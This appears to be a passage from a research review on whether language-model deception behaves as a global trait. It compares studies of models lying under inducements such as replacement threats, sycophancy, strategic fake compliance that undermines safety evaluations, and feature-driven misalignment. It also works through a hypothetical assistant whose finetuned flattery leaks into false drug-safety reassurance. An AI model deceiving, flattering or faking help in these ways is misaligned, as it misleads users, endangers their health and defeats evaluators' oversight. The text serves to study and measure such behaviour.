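Each task had a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive, such as a warning that missing a deadline could get the model replaced. Inducements raised the rate of deception by about 42 percentage points on average. If we rank the nine models by their rates in each family and correlate the ranks, we get:

| Task families compared | Neutral version | With an inducement |
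|---|---|---|
| Tool use and coding | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Tool use and long jobs | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Coding and long jobs | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.08 |

In the neutral versions, the models seem to differ modestly in their general tendency to deceive. With an inducement, that general difference almost disappears. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived far more often than Claude Sonnet 5 in tool use (81% to 36%) but far less often in coding (22% to 68%).

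Each rate averages over many tasks, so the quirks of single tasks can't explain much of this. But with only nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before we can be fairly confident that it isn't chance. Most models also deceived in nearly all of the long jobs when given an inducement, so small differences decided their ranks. The judge was another model, Claude Fable 5, and three of the nine models it graded were also Claude models, but it agreed with human volunteers on 97 of 100 cases.

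These models look more like people with if-then patterns than like people with global traits. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same profile. On induced tasks, each deceived 36% of the time in tool use, and they deceived 68% and 64% of the time in coding and 79% and 83% in long jobs. Similar training may have given them similar patterns. In every task family, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in under 3% of neutral tasks but in 32% to 48% of induced ones, so its good record on neutral tasks was a poor guide to how it behaved when tempted.

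More temptation didn't always lead to more deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 one inducement in tool-use tasks, it deceived 58.7% of the time. With four inducements at once, it deceived 19.3% of the time and refused much more often. The researchers suggest that the combination made the manipulation easier to recognize. If people are similar, a small, innocent-looking temptation might lead them to lie more often than a blatant one would. However, this result comes from one model and one order of adding the inducements.

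*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model behaves consistently when the task stays the same. The researchers ran 11 models under 54 settings each, varying features such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness. Each model did a task once straight after a questionnaire about the behaviour being tested and once in a fresh conversation. The researchers checked whether the settings that produced more of the behaviour in one conversation also did so in the other, and correlated the models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour.

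| Behaviour | Consistency between conversations | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.98 | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| Honesty | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Risk-taking | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | −0.02 | 0.47 | −0.07 |

Sycophancy is the closest of the four tasks to telling white lies, and it showed no consistency. A model that said it intended to resist a user's opinion tended to do so only while that statement was still in the conversation. The honesty task is less relevant than its name suggests, because it measured whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, and a model can be overconfident without lying. The correlations also compare different settings of one model, so we can't use them to judge whether some models are more sycophantic than others.

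Broad personality traits were even worse predictors. The models' scores on the Big Five, a standard set of traits that includes agreeableness and conscientiousness, correlated with sycophancy, honesty and risk-taking at no more than 0.07. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found that only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, where chance would give 50%. But broad traits are weak predictors of specific acts in people too.

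Other studies mostly agree. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, lying rates changed by less than 3.3 percentage points when the games had five players instead of three, as we would expect of a local trait. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that deception was concentrated in different areas of customer service in different models. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which presents the lying test that Hu's team used, no one type of scenario accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. Because this result averages over all the models, it could reflect either a global trait or models that each lied in different types of scenario.

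Some models respond to a harmful request by pretending to help and giving a deliberately useless answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no relationship between how readily models did this and how often they lied on MASK. So among the models that both tests covered, those that deceived to prevent harm weren't noticeably more likely to lie in general.

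*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) also reports broader patterns inside models that work like traits, which researchers can control and which affect behaviour in different situations. Wang's team had similarly made GPT-4o misaligned on many subjects by strengthening one internal feature. A model could therefore behave inconsistently from task to task and still contain a feature that, when strengthened, makes its conduct worse nearly everywhere. This possibility matters more to the corruption claim than the rankings do. As with the colleagues and their expense claims, every kind of dishonesty could become more common even if correlations between tasks are low. Whether training on small lies would strengthen such a feature is still an open question.

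### An assistant that praises bad poems

Suppose a developer finetunes an assistant to tell users that their poems are wonderful, even when it rates them as bad. A user then says that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and hopes he can take ibuprofen for his back. The unwelcome truth is that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

If the insincerity has spread completely, the assistant tells him that ibuprofen is fine. If it is fully contained, the assistant warns him about the bleeding and suggests that he ask his doctor or pharmacist for an alternative. With 0.5% leakage, it gives the warning 995 times in 1,000 and the false reassurance the other 5 times. In a million conversations with one such question each, the totals would be:

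| What happened to the habit | False reassurances |
|---|---|
| Full spread | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5% leakage | 5,000 |
| Full containment | 0 |

Full spread is an extreme case. Even the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time on the selected questions. At that rate, about 200,000 out of a million reassurances would be false.

The same leakage would matter much less in one person. If Tom has 20 chances a year to deceive someone about something serious, a rate of 0.5% means one lie in ten years. His friends would probably never notice, and a psychologist could hardly measure it.

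An overall rate of 0.5% can also arise in different ways. The assistant might mislead one user in 200 at random, or it might mislead only users who have also shown it a poem. If 1% of the million conversations contain a poem, and the assistant gives the false reassurance in half of those, the total is again 5,000. A user with a bad back who shares a poem then has a 50% chance of getting dangerous advice, and users who don't share one are not at risk.

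To find out which case she has, the developer can compare the assistant with a copy trained on truthful praise. She can ask each of them medical questions from users who hope for the wrong answer, and include a poem earlier in half of the conversations. How many questions she needs depends on which case she is trying to detect.

A few dozen questions would reveal full spread. Telling random leakage from containment is harder. If leakage produces false reassurances at a rate of 0.5%, 100 questions have only a 39% chance of turning up even one, and she would need about 600 for a 95% chance. If the truthful copy also gets 1% of the answers wrong, she has to distinguish an error rate of 1.5% from one of 1%. An 80% chance of doing so takes about 7,700 questions per copy, which is practical with a model. If the assistant lies only to poets, she could detect the lies only by including a poem with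 her questions, and five such questions would have a 97% chance of catching it.
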